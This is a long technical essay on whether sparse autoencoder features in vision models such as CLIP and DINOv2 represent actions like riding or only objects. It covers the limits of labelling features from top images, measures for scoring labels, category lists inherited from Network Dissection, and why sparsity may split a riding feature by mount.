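It is hard to tell whether these models lack a feature for riding or the publications just don't report one. The features that Qin and colleagues discuss by name include dog, cat, British, David Beckham, dog rose and conjunctivitis, and none is an action. But their model would be unusually easy to search, because its features respond to text as well as images. Qin and colleagues label the features by running 98,619 English words through the model to see which words activate each one most. The list draws on WordNet, a database of word meanings that includes verbs. One could enter "riding", find the features it activates, and check whether their top images include bicycles and elephants as well as horses. Qin and colleagues used words to find features for steering, but their examples were nouns, such as changing "dog" to "cat".

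That search may fail. Given a caption, Sparse CLIP ranked the matching image first 43.7% of the time, compared with 45.5% for a model with ordinary CLIP training. Qin and colleagues suggest that this gap arises because sparse training makes the model concentrate on the dominant subject of each image, while captions in this test often describe several subjects. If they are right, the model may be especially poor at representing riding, which requires a rider and a mount.

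Other collections are larger and mostly unexplored. *A suite of Vision Sparse Autoencoders* offers eight autoencoders for different layers of a CLIP model, each with 65,536 features and trained on 4.5 million web images, which are more varied than ImageNet's. The announcement shows the top images for one feature and doesn't mention any actions. At half a minute per feature, a person would need more than 4,000 hours to look through the whole collection, so it could easily contain a riding feature that no one has noticed.

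A targeted search would be quicker. Stevens and colleagues' tool lets a user select patches in a photograph and see which features are most active there, along with other images that activate them. Someone could select the patches where a rider's legs meet a horse and check whether the other images include cyclists. If the images are labelled, a computer can check every feature. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), a paper on hazards at construction sites, ranks features by how well their activations separate images with a given label from images without it. It uses separate labels for the worker, the excavator and the relation between them. Labels for riders, mounts and riding would allow the same search for a riding feature.

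## What can top images fail to show?

A feature can respond to riding in general even if its top images show almost only horses. In an invented example, a dataset contains 10,000 photographs each of people riding horses, people cycling, riderless horses and parked bicycles. The feature's activations on both kinds of riding are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, but the mean is 5 for horse riding and 4 for cycling. The feature doesn't activate on riderless horses or parked bicycles.

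Over its whole range of activations, the feature is better named "riding" than "horse riding". Its activation exceeds 3 on 98% of the horse rides and 84% of the bicycle rides, and never on a horse or bicycle without a rider. Anyone who looked only at the top images would name it "horse riding", because about 16 images have an activation above 7.95 and nearly all of them show horses (the expected number of cyclists is 0.4).

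The top images are this one-sided because the ratio between the two distributions grows towards the extreme. Among images with activation a, horse rides outnumber bicycle rides by a factor of

e^(a − 4.5)

which is 1 at an activation of 4.5 and 33 at an activation of 8. Adding more photographs of the same kinds makes the problem worse. With a million of each, the top 16 would lie above about 9.2 and include only 0.1 cyclists on average. Real activations may not follow a normal distribution, so the exact figures don't carry over, but a mild preference for horses can easily look like an exclusive one.

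The same arithmetic can also make a feature for horses look like a feature for riding. Suppose a feature responds to horses, ridden or not, and responds more strongly when the horse is large and clear. Photographers often photograph ridden horses from the side and up close, at shows and races, whereas loose horses tend to appear small, in a field. The mean response might then be 5 for ridden horses and 4 for riderless ones, and the top 16 images would again be nearly all people on horses.

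| Mean activation on | Riding feature | Horse feature |
|---|---|---|
| Person on a horse | 5 | 5 |
| Cyclist | 4 | 0 |
| Riderless horse | 0 | 4 |

One of these features represents an action and the other an object, but both would probably get the label "horse riding".

Units in real networks can respond most strongly to one subject and more weakly to another. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, studied the full range of activations in ResNet-50. They found a neuron that responded most strongly to snow and skiing, and less strongly to dog-like animals. Its top images alone would suggest that it responds only to winter sports. Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate such mixtures, so cases this stark should be rarer among their features than among neurons.

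Oikarinen and Weng propose describing a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, with weights fitted to predict its activation on every image. The invented riding feature would be roughly "5 × horse riding + 4 × cycling", which shows that it responds to both but more strongly to horse riding.

### A different dataset can give a different name

The researcher who trained the 2024 autoencoder on CLIP's class token asked whether its top images might hide a spurious correlation. ImageNet had clearly influenced some of them. The images for an "Italy" feature included a surprising number of ambulances, and those for a "Harry Potter" feature included a surprising number of bridges. As a check, the researcher generated images to activate four features, labelled tennis, Border terriers, mushrooms, and birds on branches or in foliage. The images matched the labels, and the tennis ones contained the letters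 "ATP", for the Association of Tennis Professionals.

This is some evidence that the four labels are not artifacts of ImageNet, because the generated images did not have to resemble any photograph in the dataset. But an image generated to activate a feature as strongly as possible, like the top images, shows only what activates the feature strongly. For the invented riding feature, the method would probably produce a horse and rider. It also required too much computation and was too sensitive to its settings for the researcher to apply it to every feature.

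Research on language models had already shown how much the dataset matters. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied neurons in the last layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. On questions from Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. On passages from Wikipedia, they described events and began with a date. On sentences from novels, the printed examples all described someone taking an object out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. Someone who had seen only the examples from novels could have concluded that the neuron represented an action.

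Two annotators examined sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were top sentences or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for neurons, but in only 14% of the sets of random sentences. They also both found a pattern in 82% of the sets of top sentences for random directions in BERT's space, which wouldn't be expected to represent anything. Neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets.

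Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction are often neighbours and have something in common. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space, so the furthest sentences change from one dataset to the next. But for about 2% of the word-neuron pairs the team checked, the word became steadily more or less common in all four datasets as the neuron's activation increased, which would almost never happen by chance.

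That study examined neurons and random directions in a language model, before autoencoders were used for this purpose. It is unclear how often vision features change their apparent meaning in the same way. The check is easy to repeat, since it only requires ranking a second set of images. On street photographs with no horses in them, the invented riding feature would get the label "cycling". If one dataset gave the label "horse riding" and another gave "cycling", that would be a good reason to suspect that the feature represents riding in general.

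### Some features depend on what the active patches leave out

A feature can be active on patches that did not make it fire, as the "despair" feature in CLIP showed. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a recurring pattern of this kind in DINOv2. They trained an autoencoder with 32,000 features and calculated how much each contributed to an ImageNet classifier. For rabbits, foxes, cats and some other categories, one of the three most important features was active across much of the picture but not on the animal.

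A feature can look like a background detector in its top images even though its activation depends on an animal elsewhere in the picture. Fel and colleagues covered parts of the image to see which ones the activation depended on, and it disappeared when they covered the animal. They call these "Elsewhere" features, and describe what they encode as "not the object, but the object exists". They suggest that spreading evidence about the animal over the whole picture may help the model when the animal is partly hidden.

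An explainer given only the active patches, as in Zhang and colleagues' procedure, would receive an image with the animal blacked out and might label the feature "grass". The result could be more misleading for an image of someone riding a horse. An "Elsewhere" feature for horses might well be active on the rider, because the rider is not the horse. Its heatmap could then suggest a feature for riders or riding, although the activation depended only on the horse. The examples don't show how many of the 32,000 features behave this way.

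Top images help even less when a unit responds to the absence of something. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) say in *What is Missing?* that a unit encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an image lowers the unit's activation. Such a unit can arise from a positive connection to one detector and a negative connection to another. For example, horses could activate a unit while riders suppress it.

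Suppose a unit responds to horses, but its activation falls when somebody gets on. Its top images would all show riderless horses, and so could those of a plain horse feature. An explainer would label both "horses", even though the first unit carries information about riding. An object label can therefore hide sensitivity to an action, and the label "horse riding" can also be given to a feature that only detects horses.

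Hesse and colleagues tested whether image classifiers contain units of this kind. For each unit near the end of a network, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a small patch into a corner of each image. In ResNet-50, the average activation fell from 0.18 to 0.16 with a random patch and to 0.03 with a patch of the kind that activated the unit least. The effect was smaller in a vision transformer, where the average fell from −0.14 to −0.18 with a random patch and to −0.24 with a least-activating one. In the examples they inspected, the absent thing was often a feature of a related category, such as another breed of dog, but they didn't test actions.

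An autoencoder would make such suppression harder to see because it sets negative scores to zero. A rider who suppresses a feature and an unrelated teapot would both give an activation of zero. Telling them apart requires the scores from before that step.

### The same examples can fit an action and an object

Even representative examples may not show whether a feature's name should be a verb or a noun. Neuronpedia, a public website of autoencoder features and their labels, lists two features from the language model GPT-2 that seem, from their labels, to respond to similar text. One is labeled both "words related to riding things or vehicles" and "references to riding various modes of transportation, particularly bicycles and horses". The other is labeled "references to vehicles, particularly bikes and horses".

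A horse isn't a vehicle, though. Bikes and horses are both things people ride, so the second feature's label names objects but groups them by an action. A passage about someone riding a bike to a stable could easily get either kind of label.

The words that each feature makes more likely in the model's output don't show what the feature responds to. For the feature with the "riding" labels, these words include "brakes", "wagon" and "carts". For the one with the "vehicles" label, they include "rode", "ride", "riding" and "atop", along with "subway" and "elevator". One might swap the labels based on these words alone, but a feature that is active after "riding a" could well promote "wagon" as the next word.

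In a photograph of a person riding a horse, no patch shows the action by itself. Text is easier to check because "riding" and "horse" are separate words, so a researcher can see which one activates the feature.

### Scoring a label on more than the top images

Asking people whether a label fits the top images will not reveal most of these mistakes. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) point out in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that this test measures only the share of strongly activating images that fit the label. In their example, a unit is active on dogs and cats but no other animals. "Pet" and "animal" both get a perfect score because both fit every image that activates the unit. Measuring the share of images fitting the label that activate the unit would instead miss labels that are too narrow, because "dog" and "cat" would score perfectly along with "pet".

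Overlap takes both kinds of error into account. Here it compares whole images instead of regions: the number that fit the label and activate the feature, divided by the number that do at least one of the two. The invented riding feature gives these results, counting an activation above 3 as active:

| Label | Top 16 images that fit | Overlap across all images |
|---|---|---|
| Horses | 98% | 0.34 |
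| Horse riding | 98% | 0.53 |
| Riding | 100% | 0.91 |

The top images hardly distinguish the three labels, whereas the overlap clearly favours "riding". But this result depends on the threshold. Counting only activations above 7.95 would give "horse riding" about twice the overlap of "riding" and repeat the original mistake.

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures for scoring labels by making correct labels too narrow or too broad and checking whether the score fell. Overlap passed, and so did the correlation between label and activation across the whole dataset. Measures calculated on a mixture of top images and random images failed, although researchers often use such a mixture to save effort.

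Chiaburu and colleagues use a mixture of top and random images in a score they adapted from research on language models. A good description should let someone predict the feature's activation on new images. Their language model first describes a feature from the captioned tiles of five top images. It then receives the description and the captions for ten other images, five top and five random, and predicts the activation on every tile. The feature's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

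In their user study, people wrote the descriptions and made the predictions by looking at the images themselves. Their scores on individual images had a correlation of 0.62 with the language model's. With only 14 images and two features, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87, so the true agreement could be anywhere from slight to very close. In a separate control, shuffling the captions among the tiles reduced the average score in one configuration from 0.35 to −0.01, which shows that the captions carry relevant information.

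Chiaburu and colleagues compared this score with six standard measures, using 27 combinations of autoencoder, encoder and dataset. Of the 21 possible pairs of measures, only three had a correlation stronger than 0.6, positive or negative, and none of the three included the new score. Two of the three correlations were in the opposite direction from what theory predicts. For instance, autoencoders with fewer active features tended to have more near-duplicate directions.

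The published averages imply that the new score has a correlation of about 0.22 with reconstruction quality and about −0.33 with the monosemanticity score, which measures how similar a feature's activating images are. Like Clarity, the monosemanticity score is probably biased against features for actions. Researchers comparing video models have also found another flaw in this kind of score.

Predicting activations seems a better test than similarity, but this version would probably not separate "riding" from "horse riding". The five top images would nearly all show horses, and five random images from a varied dataset would rarely show anyone riding anything, so the two labels would lead to almost the same predictions. The description prompt also suggests shapes, textures, colours and object parts as possible answers, but doesn't mention actions.

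A feature's description can score highly and still be doubtful. One DINOv2 feature, learned from bird photographs, was described as responding to green vegetation, and the description scored 0.76. But among the tiles used to write the description, one of blue sky and clouds had an activation of 6 out of 10, as high as a tile of a leaf, and two tiles of feathers had activations of 3. Perhaps the feature responds to the surroundings of certain birds, as an "Elsewhere" feature would, and those surroundings are usually green.

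### Why researchers still start with top images

Finding top images only requires running the model once over a dataset, without any labels. By contrast, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, estimate that having three people check one label for one unit against every image in a dataset would cost about $600. At that price, checking one label for each of the 131,072 features in Zhang and colleagues' autoencoder would cost about $79 million.

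They reduced the cost roughly 150-fold, to about $4 per label. Raters mostly saw images that strongly activated the unit and that an image-text model scored as likely to fit the label, and a statistical correction accounted for this selection. A further calculation allowed for the raters' error rate of about 13%. For a rare concept, that error rate can produce more false matches than true ones. Even at $4 per label, checking the full autoencoder would cost about half a million dollars, and someone would still have to propose the labels first.

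Top images work well for proposing labels. "Horse riding" is the wrong name for the invented feature, but it suggests testing a riderless horse and a cyclist, ideally with pairs of images that differ only in the action. A researcher can also improve the first guess with very little effort by looking further down the ranking. Among 16 images drawn at random from those with activations between 3 and 5, about nine would show cyclists.

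A stronger defence of using top images is that high activations may affect the model most. When a feature is more active, it adds more of its direction to the reconstruction, and weak activations may be partly noise. Oikarinen and Weng ran a similar test on neurons, removing each one from ResNet-50 in turn and recording the change in accuracy and error on ImageNet's validation images. The 15 images that most activated a neuron, 0.03% of the total, accounted for 0.26% of its effect on average. Each of these images mattered almost nine times as much as an average one, but more than 99% of the effect came from other images. The top tenth of images accounted for 31% of it.

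An autoencoder feature is inactive on most images, so its effect is probably concentrated on fewer images than a neuron's, though not necessarily on the top 16. If the effect of the invented riding feature were proportional to its activation, 44% of its total effect would be on photographs of cyclists.

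## Why do published lists of feature types rarely include actions?

Some researchers sort features into types, such as objects, textures and colours, and report results for each type, but they almost never include actions. In the main published examples, the researchers fixed the list of types in advance, so a feature for riding would have been assigned to another type. The absence of actions from these lists therefore does not necessarily mean that vision models have few features for them.

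### Six categories and no place for riding

Zhang and colleagues use the same six categories as Lanza and colleagues: scene, object, part, material, texture and colour. After the explainer describes a feature, a language model assigns it a category based on the description. In the prompt they print, Lanza and colleagues instruct the model to choose exactly one of the six and output nothing else. The category therefore leaves out any action in the description. For example, the model would have to label "people riding horses" as an object or a scene.

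Zhang and colleagues put some of their examples in categories that fit poorly, listing "plant growth" as a scene and "written words or phrase" as a texture. "Growth" may just mean greenery here, which would make "scene" reasonable, but a written word is not a texture in any ordinary sense.

Both groups report scores for each category. In this table, the last column comes from Lanza and colleagues and the others from Zhang and colleagues.

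| Category | Overlap with outline | CLIP similarity to description | Descriptions that experts accepted | CLIP match to category name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 0.20 | 24.4 | 70% | 26.58 |
| Object | 0.19 | 24.0 | 85% | 39.02 |
| Part | 0.21 | 23.5 | 60% | 20.93 |
| Material | 0.39 | 24.1 | 95% | 4.98 |
| Texture | 0.21 | 20.9 | 80% | 9.61 |
| Colour | 0.10 | 20.3 | 60% | 25.76 |

None of these columns shows how many features are in each category. The 0.39 for materials means that descriptions of materials match the active regions comparatively well, not that 39% of features represent materials. Lanza and colleagues calculated the last column by comparing each feature's images with the name of its category, such as "object". Its values add up to 127, so they aren't percentage shares either.

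That column is doubtful even as a measure of fit. When Lanza and colleagues used ALIGN instead of CLIP, every category scored between 16.57 and 16.94. If the score is a percentage divided among the six names, chance would give 16.67. ALIGN's scores would then not distinguish the categories, and CLIP's high score for objects might only mean that the word "object" fits almost any photograph.

Zhang and colleagues' margins of error are weak evidence of how many features each category contains, because averages over more features vary less. On random images, the margins were narrowest for objects and widest for materials, so objects are probably the largest category. But some of those "objects" could be actions. If one feature in ten represented an action, the language model would have spread those features over the six categories, and readers couldn't tell from the table.

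Zhang and colleagues wrote that the features of a model like LLaVA "should not be limited" to the six categories, and they found the "people eat foods" feature by looking at individual cases. Lanza and colleagues count features only by whether their input is textual, visual or multimodal. As an example of a multimodal feature, they suggest one that takes an object or region from the image and a property, relation or action from the text, although a photograph can show an action too.

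### Where the six categories came from

The categories in these lists are older than sparse autoencoders for vision. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) labelled the individual units of image classifiers automatically, using a dataset called Broden that merged several existing ones. Broden has labels for 584 objects, 468 scenes, 234 parts, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. Apart from the colours, which a program assigned, the categories reflect what the makers of the earlier datasets had chosen to label, which did not include actions.

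To label a unit, Bau and colleagues first set a threshold that the unit's activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all the images. The positions above that threshold form the unit's active region in each image. Bau and colleagues then scored each concept by the same kind of overlap that Zhang and colleagues later used, but totalled over all images with labels of the relevant category. The unit gets the label with the highest overlap, if that overlap exceeds 0.04.

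This rule can go wrong in two ways for a unit that responds to riding. If no label reaches 0.04, the unit seems to have no meaning. If "horse" reaches 0.05, the unit is labeled a horse detector because nothing on the list fits better. Bau and colleagues acknowledged the first problem, that a unit matching a concept missing from Broden will score poorly, and planned to add more kinds of concept.

### Adding actions to the list

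Researchers working on video added actions to Broden two years later. For *Multi-Moments in Time* (2019), they took single frames from the middle of videos in three action datasets. Online workers checked that the action was visible in each frame, and others drew boxes around the regions that mattered most for recognising it. After a final check, the researchers added 67,468 images covering 549 actions.

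They then labelled the 2,048 units in the last block of a ResNet-50 trained to recognise actions in video, each time changing only the list of possible labels.

| Labels available | Different concepts found | Units with a label |
|---|---|---|
| Broden's original categories | 185 | 1,351 |
| Actions only | 140 | 1,995 |
| Both | 211 | 2,023 |

With both sets of labels, 120 of the 211 concepts were actions. The other 91 were objects, scenes, parts, textures and a material. The original categories alone had given 185 concepts, so about half of them were gone after the action labels were added. Unit 2025, for instance, changed from "bubbly", a texture, to "surfing".

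*Multi-Moments in Time* doesn't state how many units were labeled with an action, but its other figures give a range. The 672 units that gained a label for the first time must have gained an action, since only actions were new. The paper also reports that 953 units changed their main interpretation. The number of action units is about 953 (47% of the total) if those 953 include the 672, and about 1,625 (79%) if they don't. Either way, the best label for hundreds of units was an action missing from the original list.

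These were units of a network trained on action labels, so we can't assume the result holds for CLIP or DINOv2. The researchers found the jump unsurprising in the final block of such a network, and they saw few action units in earlier blocks.

An action label is also weak evidence that a unit represents an action. The boxes contain objects as well as movements, so a unit for surfboards or breaking waves could overlap well with "surfing". Two units were labelled "burning", but one responded to smoke and the other to flames. The network associated "crawling" with babies, who do most of the crawling in the videos. When a unit labelled "highway" was switched on and all the others were switched off, the five highest-scoring actions were riding, hitchhiking, towing, swerving and driving. A unit for a place can therefore contribute to recognising riding without representing it.

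Still, the experiment shows how much a tally depends on its categories. Zhang et al. and Lanza et al. both used the 2017 categories years after this extension appeared.

### Looking for features in a tree of nouns

Another approach is to check whether the images that activate a feature form a natural group. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) did this in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* using WordNet, which arranges ImageNet's 1,000 classes in a tree. For example, Pembroke corgis come under corgis, and corgis under dogs. They trained an autoencoder on the class token at each of DINOv2's 40 layers, for a total of 491,520 features.

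For each feature, they listed the ImageNet classes that activate it and found the smallest branch of the tree containing them all. Their main measure, ontological coverage, is

coverage = classes that activate the feature / all classes in that branch

One feature at layer 24 responded to seven species of bird and had a coverage of 0.119, which implies that the branch contained 59 classes. A feature for birds in general would respond to all 59 and have a coverage of 1. A second measure shows how general the group is by averaging the number of steps from the classes up to the top of the branch.

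The test found 479 general features across all layers, each with a coverage above 0.99. In a set of random directions as large as the full set of features, only 6 reached that level, and none of DINOv2's 61,440 original coordinates did. At layer 36, 90 features each covered a whole group of classes, such as whales, warships, woodwind instruments, or sharks and rays. This is good evidence that DINOv2 represents some broad kinds of thing, although only about one in a thousand features had a coverage above 0.99.

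A general riding feature could not pass this test. Suppose it responded to five ImageNet classes: horses, mountain bikes, motor scooters, camels and elephants. The smallest branch containing both a horse and a bicycle is something like "physical object", which includes most of the 1,000 classes, so the feature's coverage would be about 0.005, however reliably it responded to riding. It would look like the many features at layer 24 that Olson and colleagues describe as activating on dissimilar classes.

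A feature for riding horses would score much better, but only because ImageNet has a single class for ordinary horses, and any feature that responds to only one class automatically has a coverage of 1. The test would therefore count an object-specific action feature as an object feature. The test was designed to look for ImageNet's hierarchy, so none of this is a flaw in it. Olson and colleagues note in an earlier paper on the same test, *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), that this hierarchy isn't necessarily the most comprehensive one for visual concepts.

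Evaluations from 2026 have a similar gap. Klotz and colleagues match features to human labels for bird attributes and everyday objects, so a riding feature would go unmatched. The images in each of their test pairs differ in a single attribute or object, such as a bird with a plain belly in one and a striped belly in the other. Chiaburu and colleagues avoid a fixed list, but most of their pictures show a single object, so few could show riding, which needs at least two.

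### What the training images leave out

An autoencoder learns features that help it rebuild its training images, so those images affect which features there are to list. In ImageNet, 118 of the 1,000 classes are dog breeds, so a dog feature helps with more than one image in ten. ImageNet's makers collected its photographs to illustrate nouns. Some show people riding, but nothing ensures that the same action appears with many different objects.

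The ambulances and bridges among the top images were one sign of this narrowness. Another was that the vast majority of features in the 2024 autoencoder, which was trained on CLIP's class token, fired rarely and in no clear pattern. The researcher who trained it suspected that fairly few features were enough to rebuild most of CLIP's activity on ImageNet photographs. CLIP had learned from a far wider range of images, so it could have a direction for riding that an autoencoder trained on ImageNet was unlikely to learn.

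*Interpreting and Steering Features in Images* (Daujotas, 2024) reported that the ImageNet autoencoder with the "being held" feature accounted for 88% of the variance in the encoder's vectors. The follow-up, *Case Study Interpreting Manipulating and Controlling CLIP* (2024), used 5 million images from LAION, an open collection of captioned web images, and the figure fell to 65%. It probably fell because web images are more varied and harder to compress, but the second autoencoder also had half as many features, which may explain part of the difference.

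Lower explained variance also makes a missing action harder to interpret. With 35% of the variance unexplained, information about riding could be in the part of the vector that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, and so be missing from any list of its features.

The published descriptions don't show that more varied images produce more action features. Daujotas mentions "relationships between objects" as well as dogs, scenes and styles when describing the ImageNet autoencoder. The examples from the LAION autoencoder include cats, patterns and fog. The researchers didn't count features by type in either project, so this contrast may only reflect which examples they chose to mention.

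The autoencoders in *A suite of Vision Sparse Autoencoders*, also trained on LAION, don't settle whether features represent actions or only objects either. Ewington-Pitsos and Goyal report in *CLIP ViT L scope* that these autoencoders explained 64% to 76% of the variance and that almost none of their features were permanently inactive. Accuracy on an automated interpretability test rose from 73% at layer 11 to 91% at layer 20. Features of either type could score well on this test, and the statistics aren't broken down by type.

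A fair comparison would train the same autoencoder design on the same vision model twice, once with ImageNet and once with web images, and then label both sets of features from a list that includes actions. If actions appeared only when the list included them, the labels would explain their earlier absence, and if they appeared only with web images, the training data would explain it. The absence of actions would be evidence about the vision model itself only if they were still missing after both changes. None of the published lists comes from such a comparison.

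## Do image encoders hold the action apart from the object, and does the autoencoder keep it in one feature?

An autoencoder can have a general riding feature only if the encoder's vectors contain information about riding that applies to horses, bicycles and camels alike, and the autoencoder gathers that information into one feature. Researchers have mostly studied these two conditions separately, and seldom with actions. Their results suggest that current encoders represent actions, though perhaps differently for each kind of object, and that training a sparse autoencoder can split a concept that the encoder represents as one.

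### Early tests of verbs and word order

Early models that combined images and text handled verbs worse than nouns. *Probing Image-Language Transformers for Verb Understanding* (Hendricks and Nematzadeh, 2021) tested this with more than 48,000 image-sentence pairs covering 421 verbs. Each sentence came with one image that matched it and another that differed in the subject, the verb or the object. For a sentence about a girl lying on grass, the wrong image might show a puppy lying on grass, a girl sitting on grass, or a girl lying on a beach. The model had to judge whether each image matched the sentence.

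Every model scored lowest when the verb differed and highest when the object differed, and the frequency of the examples in the training data didn't explain the gap. But the models did poorly on the whole task, because they tended to accept any image roughly related to the sentence. The best scored 69.5%, where guessing gives 50%. In an older test that swaps one noun in a caption, the main model accepted 99.0% of true captions but rejected only 11.8% of false ones. The models' trouble with verbs may therefore have come partly from a general weakness at rejecting images and sentences that almost match.

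*Beyond Image-Text Matching* (2024) makes a similar objection to this kind of test. When the model had to fill in a hidden verb instead, it was right for more than 75% of captions. That figure may overstate how much these models get from the image, since "riding" is an easy guess for "a person ___ a horse" even without the picture.

Another criticism concerned who does what to whom. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (2022) introduced the ARO benchmark, in which a model must match an image to the correct caption rather than one with its parts rearranged, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". CLIP scores 63% on ARO's test of relations, where guessing gives 50%, and often seems to treat a caption as an unordered collection of words.

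An encoder that represents an image as the unordered collection "person, riding, horse" could not tell a person riding a horse from a horse riding a person. It could still have a general riding feature, because "riding" is a separate item in the collection. Confusing one verb with another would be stronger evidence against such a feature.

Cha, Lee and colleagues (*VerbDiff*, 2025) found such confusion in Stable Diffusion, an image generator that uses CLIP's text encoder to process prompts. It often fails to distinguish a person walking a bicycle from a person riding one. When prompted for a person holding a backpack, it tends to draw a person wearing one, and "wearing" is the most common verb for backpacks in the dataset they used. Cha and colleagues suspect that CLIP attends too much to objects. However, the generator could also have learned this tendency from its own training images, and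 none of this involves CLIP's image encoder.

### What frozen encoders reveal about actions

Researchers can test what information an image encoder captures by freezing it and training a second model on its vectors. *Dynamic Scene Understanding from Vision-Language Representations* (Pruss, Alper and Averbuch-Elor, 2025) does this with BLIP-2, a model trained on images and captions. One of its tests uses HICO-DET, a dataset of 117 actions and 80 kinds of object in 600 combinations. The task is to draw a box around the person and another around the object, and to name the action. Each kind of object appears in seven or eight combinations on average, so recognising a horse, for example, isn't enough to identify what the person is doing with it.

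Pruss and colleagues added BLIP-2's vectors to those of an existing detector, PViC, and trained the detector as before. They did this for two versions of PViC, one with a stronger image network of its own and one with a weaker one. The scores are average precision, and "rare" combinations have fewer than ten training images.

| Detector | Rare combinations | Other combinations |
|---|---|---|
| PViC, stronger network | 44.61 | 44.24 |
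| The same with BLIP-2 | 47.43 | 46.21 |
| PViC, weaker network | 32.14 | 35.45 |
| The same with BLIP-2 | 39.53 | 39.34 |

The gains were larger for rare combinations. Transfer between objects could explain this: if BLIP-2's vectors encode information about washing that applies to any object, a detector with few examples of someone washing a bus can also use examples of washing other things. But BLIP-2's training captions may also have included the rare combinations, so the pattern is only suggestive.

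In a second test, imSitu, a model must choose one of 504 verbs for a photograph. Pruss and colleagues fine-tuned BLIP-2's text decoder for this and got 58.88% right. An earlier system built on CLIP had reached 58.19%, and CoFormer, which starts from a network trained on ImageNet's object labels, had reached 44.66%. Encoders trained on captions clearly provide a lot of information that helps predict the verb, although some of it is about objects.

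Pruss and colleagues also compared encoders more directly, by training a linear classifier to predict the imSitu verb from each encoder's frozen vectors. BLIP-2 did best, and the large version of CLIP also did well. Encoders with better verb scores tended to help more on HICO-DET too. Training on captions could explain part of the two leading encoders' advantage over DINOv2, which learned from images alone. Size could also explain part of it, because the comparison used the base version of DINOv2, which is much smaller than the other two.

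BLIP-2's vectors were less useful for locating things. When Pruss and colleagues replaced CoFormer's image network with BLIP-2, its score for naming and locating the participants fell from 29.05 to 27.27, but using both networks together raised it to 41.96. An encoder may therefore encode that someone is riding without encoding precisely where, which would make a riding feature's activation map hard to interpret.

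### One direction for riding, or one for each mount?

A linear classifier can learn to recognise riding even if the encoder has no common representation of it. The classifier adds up weighted evidence, so it can give one weight to signs of a person on a horse and another to signs of a person on a bicycle. A general feature needs more than this. If v is the encoder's vector for a picture, and the pictures in each pair differ only in whether someone is riding, then we need

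v(ridden horse) − v(loose horse) ≈ v(ridden camel) − v(loose camel)

If the encoder combined concepts by adding separate directions, the two differences would be equal, and each would be the riding direction. They needn't be identical, but they must overlap substantially. If they don't overlap at all, the encoder represents horse riding and camel riding separately, and no autoencoder could find one direction for both.

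The closest experiments are about colours and shapes. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, first confirmed that CLIP is bad at matching scenes of two objects to captions. For an image of an orange square and a blue triangle, for example, it had to score the right caption higher than one with the colours swapped, and it did so in only 50% to 58% of cases, depending on the dataset. They then trained linear classifiers on the image vectors alone to name the colour or other attribute of a given object in a two-object scene. The classifiers were right 95% to 99% of the time on combinations kept out of training, compared with 12% to 25% for guessing.

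As a control, they trained an encoder to register which colours were present but not which object had which colour. The same kind of classifier reached only 66% with the control's image vectors, so CLIP's vectors must contain more than a list of colours and shapes. A linear classifier could also detect a single red sphere among green spheres and red cubes with more than 80% accuracy, in scenes of up to 35 objects. But accuracy at naming an object's colour fell from about 90% with two objects to about 60% with many.

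Koishigarina and colleagues concluded that the fault lies in how CLIP matches images to text. They tested this by multiplying the text vectors by one learned matrix, leaving both encoders unchanged. The score on ARO's relations rose from 63% to 82%. Some of that gain might come from learning to avoid odd captions, such as the one about grass eating a horse. But the score for swapped words also rose, from 62% to 74%, on SugarCrepe, a benchmark whose wrong captions are meant to sound sensible. So CLIP's failure to choose the right caption is poor evidence that its image vectors lack information about the action.

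These results don't show that a colour has the same direction for every shape. Each kind of object had its own classifier, and the one for cubes could rely on a different direction for red than the one for spheres. A similar experiment with one riding classifier for horses and another for bicycles would have the same limitation. Training a single riding classifier on horses and bicycles and testing it on camels would be more informative.

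### Why sparsity can favour "horse riding"

Suppose the encoder does add separate directions. Let h be the direction for horses, b for bicycles and r for riding, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. The vector for a ridden horse is then h + r, and the vector for a parked bicycle is b. At least two sets of features can rebuild all four kinds of picture perfectly:

| Picture | Active features in a general set | Active feature in a narrow set |
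|---|---|---|
| Ridden horse | horse, riding | horse riding |
| Loose horse | horse | riderless horse |
| Ridden bicycle | bicycle, riding | cycling |
| Parked bicycle | bicycle | parked bicycle |

The general set has three features, and the narrow set has four. But if the pictures are equally common, the general set averages 1.5 active features per picture and the narrow set only one.

Both of the usual training rules favor the narrow set. With a penalty on the sum of activations, the penalty for a ridden horse is 1 + 1 = 2 in the general set. The narrow set uses a single feature along h + r, which has length √2, so the penalty is about 1.41, or 29% less. Under TopK, the narrow set frees one of the k places for something else in the picture. Neither rule penalizes having more features available.

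The encoder half of an autoencoder can also produce the narrow set in one linear step. A "riderless horse" feature with weights h − r scores 1 on a loose horse and 0 on a ridden one. A "horse riding" feature with weights h + r and a bias of −1 scores 1 on a ridden horse and 0 on a loose horse or a cyclist. The "riderless horse" feature is a horse feature that turns off when there is a rider, like the units Hesse and colleagues described in image classifiers.

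The number of available features limits how far an autoencoder can split riding by mount. With n kinds of mount, one shared riding feature plus a feature for each mount makes n + 1 features, while a separate riding feature for each mount brings the total to 2n. Twenty mounts would therefore take 21 features or 40. A small autoencoder may have to share one riding feature across mounts, while a large one has room for separate features. Researchers can check this with controlled image pairs. The saving from a separate feature also depends on how common the combination is. If the training images include 5,000 people on horses and five on elephants, a feature for elephant riding would save almost nothing.

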